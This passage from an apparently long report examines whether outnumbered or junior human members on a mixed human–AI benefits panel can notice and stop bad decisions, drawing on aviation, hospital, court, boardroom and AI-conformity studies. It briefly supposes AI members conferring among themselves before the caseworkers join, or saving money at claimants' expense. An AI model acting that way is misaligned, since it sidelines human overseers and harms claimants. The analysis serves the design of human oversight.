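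Crews challenged errors of judgement, such as continuing an unstable approach to the runway, less often than procedural errors. In the documented cases, they failed to challenge at least 28 of 51 errors of judgement (55%) and 11 of 73 procedural errors (15%). The true shares may be higher, because the records did not always show whether anyone had objected.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994), a letter to the aviation regulator, suggests why decisions are harder to challenge. A first officer has to conclude that the captain is wrong, choose a moment to say so, and risk appearing to question the captain's authority. Of the 28 unchallenged decisions, 20 were failures to act. Such a failure may give no signal that it is time to speak, so the first officer may wait, hoping the captain will correct it. If the benefits panel never telephones the employer, that is also a failure to act, and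 a new caseworker could easily wait for someone else to suggest the call.

The accident records have two serious limits. Investigators could not tell whether a first officer had missed a mistake or had noticed it and kept quiet. The study also left out flights on which a first officer objected, the captain listened and everyone landed safely, so it cannot show how often first officers catch mistakes.

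First officers also had more monitoring to do, because the captain was flying in over 80% of the accidents, compared with about half of ordinary flights. This might mean flights are safer when the junior pilot flies and the senior one watches, but the NTSB said it could not draw any conclusion from the difference.

Airlines responded to accidents like these with crew resource management, which trains crews to share information, question decisions and accept being questioned. Research by NASA and the regulator found that attitudes improved after an introductory course but tended to slip back without refresher training. In 2001 the psychologist Eduardo Salas and his colleagues reviewed 58 studies of the training. Crews generally liked it, learned from it and changed their behaviour, but the reviewers could not establish whether it made flying safer. Airline accidents are rare, and aircraft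 and procedures were improving at the same time.

The training did not end the problem. In 1997 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted about 15 accidents at major airlines from 1983 to 1995 in which pilots did not apply the training's principles correctly. One was a 1994 crash in Charlotte, North Carolina, that killed 37 people. The wind suddenly changed direction, the captain gave a wrong order, and the first officer did not question it.

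### Nurses and junior doctors

Hospital studies can provide more evidence about silence, because researchers can ask staff what they noticed. Okuyama, Wagner and Bijnen (2014), in *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, reviewed 26 studies of doctors and nurses. In several, staff said they had hesitated to speak even when they knew a patient was at risk.

Their reasons involved all three ways of being junior. Staff feared reprisals or conflict with colleagues, worried about looking incompetent, and felt they did not know enough. They also kept quiet when they expected speaking up to change nothing. In one study, nurses described raising a concern as high-risk and low-benefit.

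That last reason means the steps in the formula notice × speak × change can affect one another, because people may be less likely to speak when they are unlikely to change the decision. A veto could therefore raise both the chance that a member speaks and the chance that her objection changes the decision. If the member in the earlier example mentions 60% of the faults she notices instead of 40% because she knows her objection will count, a veto lets her stop 30% of bad decisions instead of 20%. She may also raise more mistaken objections.

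Rank affects whom people are willing to correct. Murphy, in *To err is human. To speak up?*, describes a study in which doctors in training were much less likely to speak up about unprofessional behaviour by a senior physician than by a nurse or another trainee. Some juniors speak without quite objecting. *Facing hierarchy* describes eight obstetrics trainees in a simulated emergency where their supervisor made a dangerous decision. One of their strategies was to report only clinical facts, leaving the supervisor to work out that something was wrong. A caseworker who says only "the payslip gives a different date of birth" is doing the same. An AI member might draw the right conclusion, or might record the discrepancy and uphold the refusal.

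Rank also seems to affect who gets heard. In *The influence of professional identity on how the receiver receives and responds*, hospital staff said a senior colleague's concern would sway them more often than a junior's. These were survey answers, and people may react differently on a busy ward.

Training gets people to speak up more. Chen, Wu and Kang (2023), in *Assertive communication training for nurses to speak up*, pooled 11 studies and found a significant improvement in nurses' behaviour, but no significant improvement in their attitude or confidence. Nurses may therefore learn what to say while remaining just as nervous about saying it. Few of the studies that Okuyama and colleagues reviewed measured what happened to patients. There is good hospital evidence on why juniors stay silent, but much less on how many bad decisions they would stop by speaking up.

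### New members at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, offers an unusual test of how being on the record affects less experienced members. Its staff taped the meetings to help write the minutes, and members believed the staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993 most members learned that typed transcripts had survived. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended this policy to transcripts of new meetings.

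In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) used software to analyse what 19 members said in the four years before and after the discovery. Newcomers have more reason to worry about their reputations, because outsiders know less about their ability. The researchers therefore tested whether newcomers changed more than colleagues with 20 more years of experience in the Federal Reserve. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced all members equally, such as a recession.

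In each meeting's discussion of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, newcomers began to use more numbers. Relative to the veterans, the increase was 48% of the average before 1993. Newcomers also brought up a wider range of topics.

The chairman, Alan Greenspan, gave his view first in the discussion of interest rates that followed. Relative to veterans, newcomers' statements then fell by 34% of the earlier average and their questions by 52%. Newcomers also kept to a narrower range of topics, and the software's estimate of how likely they were to go along with Greenspan rose slightly. When Hansen and colleagues used an existing hand-coded record of dissent, the effect was not statistically significant. The evidence that newcomers asked fewer questions is therefore stronger than the evidence that they disagreed less.

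Newcomers nevertheless gained influence by one measure, as the topics they raised became better predictors of what their colleagues, including Greenspan, discussed later. Hansen and colleagues conclude that better preparation helped at least as much as conformity hurt. But a chairman can take up a newcomer's topic and still make the decision he had planned, so this measure doesn't show that newcomers stopped bad decisions.

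The economist Calomiris (2020) notes that the governors on the Federal Reserve's central board in Washington almost stopped dissenting in the committee's formal votes between 1994 and 2013. The presidents of the regional banks cast 72 of the 76 dissenting votes. In his account, members negotiate embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting, so a unanimous vote doesn't show whether they disagreed.

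For the benefits panel, this suggests that the agency could keep each caseworker's written notes on an appeal but not record who said what in the discussion. Keeping the notes would give each caseworker a reason to read the file carefully. The drawback is that a claimant who wants to know why she lost her rent money would learn less.

### Who votes first

Greenspan spoke first in the debate on interest rates, but some courts have deliberately had their most senior member speak last. Under the rules of the Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law compiled around 200 CE, judges in property cases begin with the greatest among them, but in capital cases they begin "from the side", where the junior judges sat. According to the Talmud, this is so that a junior judge does not have to contradict a senior one who has already spoken. Under the Mishnah's rules, students watching a capital trial may also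 argue for acquittal but not for conviction, so their inexperience cannot help condemn an innocent person.

Armies adopted a similar order. The American Articles of War of 1806 required voting in a court martial to begin with "the youngest in commission". Modern American courts martial use secret written ballots instead, and the most junior member collects and counts them. The rules also forbid members to use their rank to control how others vote.

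Experiments show that people copy earlier votes even when nobody has rank. In 1997 the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt asked groups of six to guess which of two urns the researchers were using. Two-thirds of the balls in one urn were marked A, and two-thirds of those in the other were marked B. Each person privately saw one ball and guessed aloud, for money.

Suppose the first two people both say A. The third sees a B ball but can infer that the others probably each saw an A ball, so A is still the better guess. If she says A, the fourth person learns nothing from her, and everyone after that has the same reason to copy. Yet the first two people will both see a misleading ball one time in nine (1/3 × 1/3). People began copying in this way in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier guesses gave them a reason to.

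Having juniors vote first stops them from copying their seniors, but the second caseworker can still copy the first. Juniors must also vote before hearing anything from their seniors that might have helped them. In a 2001 model of experts who want to look well informed, the economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen found that having the least able speak first is not always best.

The rule is plausible, but nobody has shown that it works. Its long use in courts doesn't prove it, because those courts did not compare similar cases decided under different voting orders. The urn experiment supports only the narrower point that people often copy earlier votes when they can see them. Simultaneous secret ballots prevent this copying more completely, and nobody has to decide who is junior.

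Voting in order of rank, with the most junior first, could fail to protect the human on a panel with AI members. If the caseworker is the chair, she would vote last, after seven AI systems with more skill and information had already agreed, and would face the pressure the rule was meant to remove. If the panel votes in sequence, the humans should probably go first whatever their titles.

### Whether human members will grow more junior

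The caseworkers could become more junior relative to the AI even if their own skills stayed the same, because the AI could improve. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article from July 2026, compares scores on a set of doctoral-level science questions. Experts with PhDs answer about 65% correctly. A leading model scored 39% in late 2023, and the best model in 2026 scores about 94%.

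In the earlier example of shared errors, the human found 10 of the 50 faults that every AI member missed. If better AI members miss only 10, she finds two, though her skill has not changed. The panel therefore gains much less from her, while she raises as many mistaken objections as before.

People who use a system that outperforms them don't necessarily do as well as it does. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

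People may also lose skills they already have. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish colonoscopy centres. After doctors began using AI to help find precancerous growths, they found such growths in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI, down from 28.4% before. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist, a medical magazine.

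The study compared different patients before and after, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several objections to it. The two groups differed in ways that affect detection, only 19 doctors took part, and the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Neither the number of growths found per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had become less skilled.

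A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of procedures at the start and 27.2% at the end. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's rate had changed significantly from start to finish. Some of the less experienced doctors did few procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

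Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some procedures when researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. But the caseworkers on the benefits panel would work beside the AI members every day, so they might not get the time away from AI that they would need to recover their skill.

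Another problem is that the caseworkers are still learning the job. Experiments on learning with AI have had mixed results. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin found that software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz. Their study had 52 participants (*Brainrot*, 2026). In a study of 211 people, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test taken without it, and most of that gain remained a week later.

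How people use the assistant may explain the difference. In the study by Contractor and Reyes, the gains were mostly among people who asked the assistant to explain ideas, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had it. In trials with 1,222 people in total, AI help harmed later unaided work, mainly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the weaker learners may have been the ones who asked for answers.

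A caseworker who reads seven AI opinions before voting is given solutions before she has worked out her own. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, found that people who asked for AI help did worse once it was no longer available. It suggests that systems might encourage people to try a problem before they get help. On the benefits panel, each caseworker could decide a share of the appeals alone and record her reasons before she sees the AI members' opinions. That would give her practice and keep her from copying their votes. She would need far more than 20 minutes for each of those appeals, so the agency would have to hire more caseworkers or let claimants wait longer.

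## Earlier required minorities: worker directors, lay judges and lay committee members

Long before anyone proposed AI members, some bodies reserved seats for people who would be outnumbered, outranked or both. Employees joined company boards, laypeople sat beside professional judges, and outsiders joined the committees that approve medical research. These people resemble the caseworkers on the benefits panel more than token saleswomen or first officers do, because they held their seats by rule or agreement and the other members had to accept them.

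Most of these required members, however, were there mainly to bring in an interest or experience that the others lacked, and only partly to find mistakes. Researchers have therefore measured outcomes such as wages and convictions, which can show whether the required members changed decisions but often not whether they improved them.

### Worker directors at British Steel

In 1967 the British Steel Corporation, a nationalised company, agreed with the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, to appoint some of the corporation's employees as directors, though no law required it. The TUC drew up a shortlist, and the corporation appointed directors from it. The aims were to bring shop-floor knowledge to the boards, involve employees in policy and symbolise better relations with management. The new directors had to give up any union office they held.

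The worker directors at first sat on the boards of the corporation's divisions, not on its main board. Each divisional board only advised the division's managing director, so a worker director could persuade every other member and still not change a decision.

When the corporation and the unions reviewed the scheme in 1972, the unions complained that managers often took executive decisions elsewhere. They also thought the worker directors had lost touch with the unions and relied too much on management's view. That would weaken the "notice" step as well, because a director who hears about a plant only from the managers who want to close it may never learn what is wrong with their case.

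The unions negotiated changes that tied the worker directors more closely to them, which was in the unions' interest. Worker directors could now hold union office and attend joint staff and management meetings. Each also concentrated on the steelworks in one area, which let them check what managers told the board. The corporation's chairman still made the final choice of directors. In 1977 the government put six trade unionists on the main board, where they were again a minority.

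### Two years at the Post Office

The Post Office experiment went further by putting union nominees on the main board from the start. A 1977 law allowed the board to grow from 12 members to 19. In January 1978 the government appointed seven union representatives and two consumer representatives for two years, according to Hansard (1979), the record of British parliamentary debates. The seven needed three of the other twelve members to win a vote, as many allies as the two caseworkers need.

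Accounts of how the board worked conflict. A peer recalled in the House of Lords that the chairman, Sir William Barlow, had written in an annual report that he was impressed by how the board had dealt with policy so far (Hansard). A former union branch official gave a different account in an article for IPA, an organisation that promotes employee involvement. He wrote that the union declined to put any senior officials on the board, and that the original directors soon began holding their own meetings beforehand, where they made the real decisions.

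This is the recollection of one branch official, who would not have been in the boardroom. If he was right, the union directors lost most of their influence even though they kept all their votes, and counting coalitions on the full board would not have shown this. Something similar could happen on the benefits panel if the seven AI members exchanged messages about an appeal before the caseworkers joined the discussion.

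By December 1979 the unions broadly wanted to continue the experiment, while management and most of the independent board members did not. The industry secretary, Sir Keith Joseph, said that it depended on agreement between the two sides, and let the appointments lapse. Opposition MPs objected, citing a Warwick University report that they said was highly critical of management's attitude and praised the unions as constructive. They had political reasons to stress those parts. Joseph had received the report two days earlier and had not read it.

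The union directors could therefore keep their seats only with the goodwill of the people they were supposed to question. That gives a minority a reason to be selective about what it disputes. A permanent legal requirement protects the seat, but it does not protect the person in it if the other members or their managers can choose a replacement.

### A third of the board in Germany

Germany requires companies with more than 500 employees to have worker-elected members on the supervisory board, which is separate from the executive board that runs the company. The supervisory board appoints and can dismiss the executives, sets their pay, and is involved in decisions such as large investments. In companies with up to 2,000 employees, workers elect a third of its members. In larger companies they elect half, but the chair, who generally represents the shareholders, can break a tie.

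Worker directors have the same vote as other directors. Most are ordinary employees, so they are junior to the executives they supervise, but they typically also sit on a works council, the elected body that represents staff. They can compare what executives tell the board with what they hear at work.

On a supervisory board of 12, four worker directors need to persuade three of the eight shareholder representatives, while six worker directors need to persuade only one of the six. If the shareholder representatives vote together, the workers lose the vote in both cases.

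*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) used a change in the law to test the effects of the one-third rule. Until 1994 the rule applied to nearly all stock corporations, however small. Parliament then abolished it for corporations that had no more than 500 employees and incorporated on or after 10 August 1994, but a late political compromise kept it for older corporations. Two similar companies founded a few months apart could therefore have different kinds of board indefinitely.

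Such a comparison would be misleading if founders had waited for the new rules, but the compromise became law within weeks and the researchers found no jump in new companies just after the cut-off date. Their main comparison covered companies founded within two years of that date.

Wages were between 0.4% and 2.3% higher in companies with worker directors, a difference too small to distinguish from zero, and the simplest comparisons ruled out an effect above 4%. Jäger and colleagues also found no effect on pay inequality within companies or on how much workers gained when their company became more productive. Companies with worker directors had more buildings, machinery and other fixed assets per worker, although some economists had predicted that worker directors would discourage investment. Estimates of the difference ranged from 56% to 80% but were too imprecise to take literally.

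Supervisory boards do not set wages directly, so the pay data do not show that the seats are a formality. A worker director might stop a reckless takeover with no visible effect on pay. The higher investment could mean that worker directors steered companies away from short-term cuts, as one at Siemens said they tried to do. It could also mean that they helped managers expand their companies at the owners' expense. The study does not test which decisions were good.

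Jäger and colleagues offer reasons why a minority on the board would have limited influence. Shareholder representatives always keep the majority of votes, so they may give way only on matters they consider unimportant. Worker directors also have a legal duty to the company and tend to be moderate.

Most votes on German supervisory boards are unanimous, which could mean either that worker directors get what they want before the vote or that they give in. In History & Policy's seminar report *Workers in the Boardroom*, Geoff Hayward, a worker director at the insurer Allianz, described a process of compromise in which members met beforehand to reach a consensus, so that the board itself could agree. Advance meetings can therefore help or harm a minority, depending on whether its members are there while others can still change the proposal.

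Michael Gold, an academic who interviewed worker directors in several European countries, told the same seminar that they specialised in employment matters to establish their credibility. This resembles the explanation of why male judges listened to female colleagues about discrimination at work. Specialising also limits the minority's influence, since colleagues who trust a director on shift patterns may give little weight to that director's views on a merger.

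### More seats, or just more information

A 1951 law gave workers in large German coal, iron and steel companies half the board seats. Jäger and colleagues cite a 1981 study by Jan Svejnar, who found that wages in those industries rose by 6%. Half the seats might achieve what a third can't, but Svejnar compared average wages across whole industries, and those could have diverged for other reasons.

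Experience in Finland suggests that votes are not always necessary. Since 1991, workers in companies with at least 150 employees have had a right to be represented in management. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) reports that each company negotiates the form of representation with its workers, and the result is mostly an exchange of information. Wages rose slightly at the affected companies, and output per worker rose more. A 2015 French law that put worker directors on the boards of large companies had results similar to those in Germany and Finland.

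Information alone should work best where the minority and the majority share a goal. A Finnish manager who learns that a machine keeps breaking down has good reason to repair it, and AI members trying to rule accurately have good reason to look at a payslip. If the AI members are saving money at claimants' expense, telling them that a claimant will lose her home may have no effect.

Worker directors vary in how much influence they report having. The University of Manchester's *The UK policy challenges implicit in board-level employee representation* gives results from Jeremy Waddington and Aline Conchon's survey of more than 4,000 worker directors, mostly in 17 European countries, between 2009 and 2012. Of the respondents, 16.0% said they were merely informed and had little opportunity to discuss matters. Another 29.2% said they were consulted, but other members took the final decision. Together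 these groups made up 81% of the respondents from France and Luxembourg, and 41% of those from Germany and Austria.

The survey also asked about restructuring, which often threatens jobs. Among directors whose companies had restructured in the past two years, 32% said they had been influential or very influential, and 41% said they had been not very influential or had no influence. Only about a quarter of recipients returned the questionnaire, and directors with no influence may have seen little point in replying. Some who claimed influence may also have overstated it.

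Waddington and Conchon warn that employees will blame a worker director for decisions the director had no power to change. They recommend training worker directors and giving them information early enough to study it and consult one another before the meeting. A caseworker who has a summary and twenty minutes lacks the time and material to study a decision and consult colleagues in this way.

### Lay judges who can outvote the professional

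Mixed courts, in which professional and lay judges decide together, make it possible to separate the effects of being junior from those of being outnumbered, because the lay judges are junior but in many of these courts hold the majority. *Recent Developments about Lay Judges in the European Union* (Machura, Kutnjak Ivković and Hans, 2023) reports that mixed courts try criminal cases in 18 EU countries.

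Germany's lower criminal courts usually have one professional judge and two lay assessors, who are ordinary citizens. The professional presides over the hearing and the deliberation, but the assessors have equal rights (Machura, 2016, *Understanding the German Mixed Tribunal*). A two-thirds majority can decide the case, so the two assessors can convict a defendant whom the professional wants to acquit.

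Deliberations are secret, so it is hard to say how often they use this power. Anecdotal accounts suggest that an assessor's chance of prevailing over the professional judge can be close to zero. *In the Name of the People* (2021), a chapter on German criminal courts, finds that assessors do contribute, mostly during deliberations. Both may be true, since an assessor can ask useful questions and still give way when the presiding judge disagrees. In a 1996 survey in Bochum and Frankfurt, assessors also complained of conditions that reflected their low standing, such as having no room of their own and having to wait in the corridor.

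Croatia's mixed courts, in their basic form, also had one professional judge and two lay judges. In 1993 researchers sent questionnaires to 56 professional judges, 175 lay judges and 142 prosecutors and other lawyers in two regions. They used status characteristics theory to explain how the judges interacted. Respondents thought lay judges in big cities disagreed with the professionals more often than lay judges in small towns did.

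The theory could explain this difference if city courts drew on people whose jobs paid better or required more education. But lay judges in a small town may also meet the judge every week, which would make disagreement awkward for other reasons. The answers describe what respondents believed about disagreement, and nobody checked them against vote counts.

Mixed courts suggest that the benefits panel should not rely on a human majority alone for oversight. Five of the nine seats would give the caseworkers a majority, but they could still let the AI members decide every case. A junior majority may not use its power to change a decision if its members doubt what they have noticed or do not want to raise it.

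### Party appointees in Swedish courts

Swedish lay judges clearly change verdicts. In a district court, one professional judge and three lay judges, called *nämndemän*, usually hear a criminal case. The political parties nominate the lay judges. *Politics in the Courtroom* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2019) examines these lay judges in Gothenburg. The same three economists carried out the Florida jury study described earlier.

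The court assigned lay judges to cases at random, so chance determined which defendants faced a member of the Sweden Democrats, a far-right party. The University of Gothenburg's *Lay judges political affiliations affect verdicts in Swedish criminal cases* reports on more than 950 cases of crimes against people from 2009 to 2012. Young defendants and those with distinctly Arabic names were substantially more likely to be convicted if one of their judges was a Sweden Democrat.

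Random assignment makes this strong evidence that lay judges can affect a verdict, but not that they improve scrutiny. A defendant's name has no bearing on guilt, so at least some of these changes were probably for the worse. People who hold seats with real power can introduce errors as well as correct them. In Florida, having a Black member in the jury pool removed a gap between Black and white defendants, while in Gothenburg a far-right lay judge widened a gap.

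Anwar and colleagues also found that some lay judges persuaded the other lay judges whose views were closest to their own, which could change the outcome. Others changed their votes when those votes no longer mattered, only to make the decision unanimous.

The second habit would make the benefits panel harder to monitor. The caseworkers' votes would seldom change the outcome, so a caseworker who doubted a refusal might vote for it anyway to avoid standing out. The agency would then see a unanimous decision and conclude that nobody had noticed a problem. The written notes suggested earlier would record her doubts, if she trusted her managers not to use them against her.

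### Outsiders on research ethics committees

In the United States, a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) usually has to approve a study before researchers can experiment on people. Federal rules require at least one member whose main concerns are not scientific and at least one who has no other connection with the institution. One person often fills both roles. An IRB needs only five members, and this person may be the only outsider.

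A board can normally approve a study at a meeting only if a non-scientist is present, but it decides by majority vote. A non-scientist could therefore delay a study by staying away, even though their vote against it might change nothing.

Most research on these members relies on interviews. Relias Media's *IRBs’ lay members want more education, respect* describes a study in which American lay members wanted more respect and more training in ethics and other research issues. Interviews with 28 members of committees that review animal experiments at four universities in western Canada suggested that having mostly scientists and insiders on a committee could bias it towards their interests.

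*Medical Dominance within Research Ethics Committees* reports interviews with ten expert and ten lay members of UK committees that review early drug trials. It draws on a sociological theory of how professions dominate other groups, and concludes that the medical profession can strongly shape ethical review. Doctors on these committees have higher status and also understand the drug. A lay member who suspects that a dose is unsafe may therefore say nothing, or accept the first reassuring answer.

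A lay member should do better with the information sheet for volunteers than with the pharmacology, because someone without medical training is well placed to notice when a volunteer would not understand it. Once the lay member points to a sentence, the other members can see the problem themselves and don't have to trust the lay member's judgment. Reviewing the sheet is therefore a stronger reason for a lay seat than the hope that an outsider will find errors in the pharmacology.

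The interviews describe how members felt and what they thought happened, but they don't measure how often members caught flawed applications. Researchers could learn more by sending the same flawed application to committees with and without lay members and comparing their decisions.

Lay members vary in number and rank. British research ethics committees have over 900 members, of whom more than 280 are lay, according to *People like you review health and social care research studies* by the Health Research Authority, which runs the committees. In the 2000s, every health ethics committee in New Zealand had a lay chair. That gave laypeople control of the discussion, which the British Steel directors and German lay assessors never had.

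Lay members were not always outsiders, though. One of the New Zealand chairs counted as lay because he was not a health professional, but he was a social scientist who researched medical ethics and worked part-time for a university that submitted a fifth of the applications his committee reviewed. He may still have been an excellent chair, and his expertise probably helped him stand up to doctors.

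A law that requires a "human" member has the same weakness, because it specifies only that the member is not an AI. The agency could fill both human seats with engineers from the company that built the AI members. These engineers would be neither junior nor short of information, but they might share every assumption in the system's design.

### Whether Norway's quota produced weak directors

A common objection to required seats is that there will not be enough qualified people to fill them. Critics raised it when Norway required public companies to give women about 40% of board seats or face liquidation. Women's average share rose from 5% in 2001 to 40% in 2008. The new directors had the same votes and duties as the men, so they were not junior under the rule.

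In 2012 Kenneth Ahern and Amy Dittmar concluded that the quota had caused a large loss in companies' market value. They used an event study, which measures how share prices move in response to news. If shares in companies with no women directors fall further than the rest on the day a minister announces a quota, investors presumably expect the quota to harm those companies. On this reading, the requirement produced weak directors, or at least investors expected it to.

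*Valuation Effects of Norway's Board Gender-Quota Law Revisited* (Eckbo, Nygaard and Thorburn, 2022) identifies three problems with measuring how the quota affected company value. Investors learned about the quota gradually, so it is difficult to tie the news to particular days. Over longer periods, the quota's effect is hard to separate from differences between companies and from the 2008 financial crisis.

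The other problem is that share prices move together, so a hundred companies falling on the same day are not a hundred independent pieces of evidence. The formula for effective votes applies here too. If the price movements of 100 companies have an average correlation of only 0.1, they count as about nine independent observations (100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.1)). A fall that looks convincing can then be due to chance.

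After allowing for these problems, Eckbo and colleagues found no statistically reliable effect on company value. In an earlier paper, *Does Gender-Balancing the Board Reduce Firm Value?*, they also looked for signs that companies had run short of good candidates. Companies had not enlarged their boards to keep the existing men, and the researchers found no significant evidence that companies had changed legal form to escape the quota. The turnover of women directors and a measure of their professional connections did not suggest a shortage either.

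The re-examination does not prove that there was no effect, but it removes much of the support for the claim that a required seat will attract a weak member. Norway had many capable women whom companies had overlooked. A benefits agency could similarly recruit experienced caseworkers, if it were willing to pay them, instead of filling the seats with staff still on probation.

### The cases compared

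The table summarizes these cases. The judgments in its last column use the steps from the formula notice × speak × change. They are rough because only the German board and Swedish court studies come close to isolating the effect of the required members.

| Case | Share of seats | Rank beside other members | Powers | Result | Notice, speak, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Steel, divisional boards | Minority | Lower: employees among managers | Could only advise the managing director | Unions complained that managers often decided elsewhere | Change failed; notice was weakened by reliance on management |
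| Post Office, 1978–79 | 7 of 19 | Union nominees, reportedly not senior officials | Full vote on the main board | Conflicting accounts; ended without management's agreement | Change probably failed if decisions moved to earlier meetings |
| German supervisory boards | One-third in the companies studied | Lower at work, equal on the board | Full vote, including on hiring and dismissing executives | No detectable effect on wages; possibly more investment | Notice had good support; change was limited by the shareholders' majority |
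| German and Croatian mixed courts | Usually 2 of 3 | Lower: laypeople beside a presiding professional | Equal vote; could outvote the professional | Some contribution in Germany; little reliable evidence on how often they prevailed | Power to change held on paper; speaking may have failed |
| Swedish district courts | Usually 3 of 4 | Lower in legal training | Equal vote | Changed verdicts, sometimes apparently through bias | Change held, for good or ill |
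| US research ethics boards | As few as 1 of 5 | Often lower in status and scientific knowledge | Equal vote; a non-scientist must normally attend | Members wanted more training and respect; effect on decisions unclear | Notice depended on the subject; change unmeasured |
| Norwegian company boards | About 40% | Equal | Full vote | No reliable evidence of lost value or a shortage of qualified women | Not measured |

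## How people act when the majority is made of AI systems

The worker directors, lay judges and committee members all sat with other people. Researchers have recently begun to put people in groups with several AI systems, and to test how AI systems respond when other members disagree with them. Each experiment matches only part of the caseworkers' situation. Some involve no bad decision to stop, and in others the person hears from the AI systems and then decides alone.

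### Describing a shape

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the benefits panel's proportions. Each group had 24 members, a mix of AI agents and people recruited at Chinese universities. In each of 40 rounds, the members met in random pairs. Both partners saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of geometric pieces, and each wrote one English sentence describing it. They then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. Higher scores earned the human players more money. The figure never changed, so a group could gradually settle on one description. The people knew that a partner might be an AI agent, but not how many agents there were.

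The table shows how similar the 24 descriptions were in the last round, on a scale where 1 means the same.

| AI share | Humans | AI agents | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.73 |

A few AI agents seemed to help the group agree, but larger numbers disrupted agreement, which returned once agents made up three-quarters of the group. In every group where at least a third of the members were AI agents, the humans moved towards the agents' original way of describing the figure significantly more than the agents moved towards the humans' way.

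The groups with 3 and 18 agents agreed about equally well, but on very different descriptions. The words that lasted included "rabbit" and "sit" with 3 agents, and "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" with 18. The average score for how far a description compared the figure to something in the real world, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.80 with 3 agents to 0.05 with 18.

As their share of the group grew, the agents influenced its wording before its ideas. Chen and colleagues traced each lasting word and idea (a cluster of similar descriptions) to whoever used it in the first three rounds after it appeared. Their score adjusts for the number of humans and agents, so 50% means both contributed equally per head. When agents made up a third of the group, they scored 61% for wording but only about 36% for ideas. When they made up 75%, they scored 100% for ideas, meaning no human had used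 any of the lasting ideas in those early rounds.

After the game, the human players reviewed nine of their rounds, guessed whether each partner had been a human or an AI agent, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. In the groups with up to 50% agents, people were less willing when they thought the partner was an AI agent. In the 75% group, they were 0.88 points more willing. But people in the 75% group also agreed least with the description their group had settled on.

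Since the game paid people to match their partners, it made sense for them to adopt wording they disliked. A caseworker might do the same if she learns that the panel responds only to objections phrased in the AI members' terms. If those terms cover only the strength of a database match, she may eventually stop asking whose payslip it is.

These results need repeating before anyone bases a legal minimum on them. Judging by the participant numbers, there was only one group at each AI share, so a difference between two conditions could come from whose description happened to catch on early. The 24 members of each group influenced one another for 40 rounds, so their responses are not independent evidence. Only six humans took part in the 75% condition. All the agents ran on Qwen models, and when the researchers repeated the 33.3% condition with a smaller one, similarity was 0.73 instead of 0.53.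 The drop in the middle may therefore be due to the model or to chance.

The task was also only to name a shape, which had no right description, so nobody could catch a mistake. People who were probably writing in a second language may have been especially ready to borrow a partner's phrases.

### Keeping a correct answer

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports an experiment using questions that had right answers. Tsuchiya and Baba recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and gave each of them 50 short profiles of one kind. Depending on the kind, participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater would want to meet their partner again.

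Participants made a prediction, read the predictions and reasons of one, three or five AI advisers, and then made a final choice. The advisers were simple statistical models, and a language model wrote up their reasons. Each adviser was right 70% of the time, compared with 64% for participants' first predictions.

The table covers the panels of three advisers, in cases where the participant had first disagreed with the majority.

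| Task | Kept a correct answer: advisers unanimous | Kept a correct answer: one adviser dissented | Switched to a correct answer: advisers unanimous | Switched to a correct answer: one adviser dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

People usually abandoned a correct answer when three advisers all contradicted it. When one adviser disagreed with the other two, people kept the correct answer about two to three times as often, much as a single ally helped participants in Asch's experiments. This is another reason for the benefits panel to buy AI members that sometimes disagree, and to show the caseworkers when they do.

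The right-hand columns show that a dissenting adviser also made people less likely to switch when the majority was correct. On the income task, people followed a unanimous panel in 90% of the cases where it was right and 79% of those where it was wrong. When one adviser dissented, the figures were 46% and 40%. People had become more independent, but hardly any better at telling good advice from bad. In signal detection terms, their criterion had changed much more than their sensitivity.

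Dissent may not explain the whole effect, because Tsuchiya and Baba did not randomly assign which cases had a dissenting adviser. The advisers disagreed about some profiles, probably the less clear-cut ones, where people might have trusted advice less anyway.

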